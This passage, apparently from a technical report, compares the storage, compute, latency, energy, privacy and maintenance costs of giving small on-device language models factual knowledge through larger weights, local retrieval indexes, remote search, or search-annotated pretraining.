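For well-known facts, extra weights take much less storage than an index. The ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 that beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA takes about 0.85 GB at 4 bits, while Co-LMLM needs its 58 GB index. SmolLM2's TriviaQA score comes from a higher-precision version, so its score at 4 bits may be a little lower. Co-LMLM was far ahead only on the rarer facts.

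Adding weights does little to improve recall of obscure facts. Moving from 3 to 8 billion parameters takes another 2.5 GB and, on the line that Bojie Li fitted to recall scores, adds about 7 points. Using the whole 58 GB for 4-bit weights would allow about 115 billion parameters and a score of about 57% on the same line, but no phone could run that model.

However, a larger model improves more than recall. In Ren's tests on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with marking criteria written by physicians, a 30-billion-parameter model scored about five times as high as the 4-billion-parameter one. Adding guideline passages to the small model's prompt didn't improve its answers on average, although individual answers were specific when the collection held the right passage and vague when it didn't.

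*SmartRAG* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a greater benefit from local search. Its smartphone system combines a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stored graph of names and the relations between them. On questions that need several documents, it competes with models up to 18 times larger. The difference probably comes from the questions, since short factual answers can come straight from a passage, while clinical advice also needs judgment.

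### Annotation and pretraining

Adding searches makes the training text much longer. In the Wikipedia corpus that Ponkshe and colleagues used, searches add 4.33 billion tokens to the 4.01 billion document tokens in each pass, more than doubling the number to process. In their web corpus, searches add 56%.

The team tested two ways of using less search text with the 360-million-parameter model. One cut each search result from about 600 characters to 50. The other kept only the two searches in each document whose results best matched the text that followed. The scores are percentages, and the ordinary model answered without looking anything up.

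| Training text | Searches per document | Computation | Single-fact questions | Several-document questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No searches (ordinary model) | 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 35.1 |
| Default | 8.2 | 1.04 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 33.7 |
| Results of 50 characters | 3.8 | 0.55 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 33.8 |
| Two searches per document | 2.0 | 0.57 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 33.5 |

The ordinary model read the corpus eight times to match the computation QueryLM used in four passes, so four passes over plain text would take half as much. If the two lighter versions of QueryLM also made four passes, the one with short search results used about 10% more computation than plain text, and the one with two searches per document used about 14% more. Both versions lost most of the ability to combine documents.

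The two-search version looks much better when the builder uses the computation it saves to train on more text. At 3.3 billion parameters and equal computation, it averaged 37.9 on the eight question sets after search-heavy fine-tuning, compared with 36.9 for the baseline and 39.4 for the default QueryLM. After standard fine-tuning, it averaged 32.5, compared with 27.5 for the baseline and 33.7 for the default. It also did about as well as the baseline on general tests, so it is probably the best choice for a builder who wants to teach search during pretraining without giving up language skill.

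It doesn't make the annotation cheaper, though, because the two best searches can be picked only after all of them have run. Ponkshe and colleagues' formula for the annotator's work is

annotator tokens = D + A × ℓ,

where D is the number of document tokens, A the number of queries and ℓ the number of tokens the annotator processes for each query.

The computing time for annotation is not reported, but it can be roughly estimated. The annotator has about 4 billion parameters, and reading a token takes about a third as much arithmetic per parameter as training on it. Reading the 64 billion document tokens behind the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM would then take about a fifth of the computation used to train that model. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model and its 28 billion tokens, the share is about half. These estimates exclude writing the queries and searching. Each corpus needs to be annotated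 only once, and the result can be reused for every later model.

Training took fairly little compute. All the web-trained models and their baselines used 2,240 GPU-hours in total. Allocating that total in proportion to the arithmetic operations used to train each model gives about 840 hours for the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM and 160 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one.

### One query from start to answer

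Cheng and Lai (2026), in *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU*, timed 120 questions on a Dell laptop, such as which city in Finland is the biggest. The laptop has a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built for the arithmetic that neural networks use. On average, a question went through three stages:

1. The system searched 3,187 Wikipedia passages by keyword and by meaning, and a second small model ranked the candidates and kept at most seven. This took 3.1 seconds.
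2. Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, read the question and the passages. The reported speeds imply a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, which took 1.3 seconds.
3. The model wrote its answer at 14 tokens per second. The remaining 5.1 seconds are enough for about 70 tokens.

Answering the question with lookup took 9.5 seconds and 315 joules in total. Without lookup, the same answer would have taken a little over 5 seconds and about 170 joules. The laptop drew about 33 watts whichever part of the chip did the work, so energy use depends almost entirely on how long the answer takes. A fully charged 55-watt-hour battery would cover about 630 questions with lookup.

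The hardware affects speed more than the search does. When the language model ran on the laptop's ordinary processor (CPU), reading the prompt took 25 seconds instead of 1.3.

| Device | Model | Chip | Seconds per answer | Joules per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (Cheng and Lai) | Qwen3, 4 billion | NPU | 9.5 | 315 |
| Laptop | Qwen3, 4 billion | CPU | 38 | 1,251 |
| Laptop | Qwen3, 4 billion | Graphics processor | 64 | 2,051 |
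| Tablet (Ren) | Gemma 4 E4B | Graphics processor | 19 | Not measured |
| Tablet | Gemma 4 E4B | CPU | 43 | Not measured |
| Tablet | Gemma 4 E2B, about half the size | CPU | 21 | Not measured |

Ren's figures are for three passages and an earlier prompt that often produced short replies, so the finished system is probably slower. The tablet is also fast, and Ren expects cheaper devices to take about twice as long on the CPU. On the CPU, the larger model's time rose from about 28 seconds with no passages to 85 with fifteen, nearly all of it spent reading the prompt. On the graphics processor, fifteen passages added only a few seconds.

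*Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025), by contrast, treats search time as negligible, citing methods that query gigabytes of text in a few microseconds. Ren's search took 1.7 seconds because the program compared the question with every passage in turn. At that rate, searching ten million passages would take more than four minutes, so an index of all Wikipedia needs its passages grouped into clusters, as in *MobileRAG*.

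Models of 1 to 3 billion parameters should answer faster. *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) measured 51 to 57 tokens per second for Qwen3-1.7B, enough to write 70 tokens in under 1.5 seconds. Searching and reading would then take up most of the wait. A small model trained to look everything up also searches more than once. Liu and colleagues' version made about 2.5 searches per HotpotQA question, which would take nearly 8 seconds at the laptop's search speed.

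Despite the size of its index, Co-LMLM adds much less text to the prompt than QueryLM. A QueryLM search adds about 1,200 characters, or 300 tokens, which the laptop's CPU would take 7 seconds to read with a 4-billion-parameter model. A Co-LMLM lookup adds a phrase of a few words. Co-LMLM also forms its query in 2.2 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, compared with 28.6 milliseconds for a variant that writes out a question. These times exclude the search of the index, which nobody has timed on a phone.

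Larger models are slower at every stage. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mobile hardware took much longer to start answering than smaller models and used more energy per token. A larger model uses this extra time and energy on every question, including those that need no facts.

### Offline use and privacy

A remote search service takes up no storage on the device, but without a connection the model can answer only from its weights. Before fine-tuning, the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM averaged 14.6 closed-book on the eight question sets, while the published Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters averaged 23.0. Qwen2.5 used about 140 times as much pretraining computation, but a builder can download it for free. For a device that is often offline and has no local index, the ordinary model, Qwen2.5, is the better choice.

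When the model searches over a network, the search service receives each query. QueryLM's queries are at most 24 tokens long, so the service receives much less information than a remote language model would from the whole conversation. But a few words can reveal an illness or the name of someone the user is writing to. The risk also grows with the number of searches, and a model without memorized facts has to search more often than an ordinary model.

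One compromise keeps private documents on the device and searches only public ones remotely. *Efficient Distributed Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enhancing Language Model Performance* (2025) describes such a system, called DRAGON, in which the device and the cloud each work from their own documents and combine their predictions as the answer is written. The cloud must still receive some form of the question to search its documents.

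Sending Co-LMLM's hidden states to a remote index wouldn't protect privacy much either, because the operator could still see which facts the index returned, even though it couldn't read the query.

### Keeping the facts up to date

Adding a document to an index is quick, and Park and colleagues' system inserts or deletes entries without rebuilding the rest. Building a large index is much slower. Cheng and Lai's laptop took 12 minutes to index ten company reports, about 2 million tokens, on its NPU and 94 minutes on its CPU. At the NPU's speed, indexing 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia would take about two weeks, so developers would have to build that index elsewhere and ship it.

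Changing a model can also force a rebuild of the index. When Ren replaced the model that turns passages into keys, the whole collection needed new keys, and fine-tuning Co-LMLM may make its index unusable in the same way. A BM25 index does not depend on a model.

A builder who stores facts in the model's weights instead of an index can update them by retraining. Luo and colleagues pretrained a 2-billion-parameter model for under $6,900, so the computing cost is manageable. But the model probably won't learn a new fact that appears in only a few documents, and the builder has to test the whole model again after every run. No study has compared the cost of maintaining an index for a year with that of retraining for a year.

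### Which option is cheapest

The answer depends on how obscure the facts are and whether the device has a connection.

| Use | Cheapest option | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a company's or user's own documents | Local index, often under 1 GB | Battery drain over a working day |
| Common facts, often offline | An ordinary model, as large as memory allows | Recall after rounding to 4 bits, at 1 to 3 billion parameters |
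| Rare or recent public facts, with a connection | Remote search | Delay, energy and price per query for a small model on a phone |
| Rare public facts, offline | A local Wikipedia index of roughly 20 to 60 GB | Any measurement of an index this large on a phone |
| Open-ended advice that needs judgment | A larger model, with passages to check it against | Whether better training in reading would let a small model catch up |

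Pretraining a model to search is worthwhile only if the builder will use it widely enough to justify the annotation, or will train several models on the same corpus. Otherwise, an ordinary small model with the same index is the better choice, because it needs no further pretraining and scores only a few points lower.
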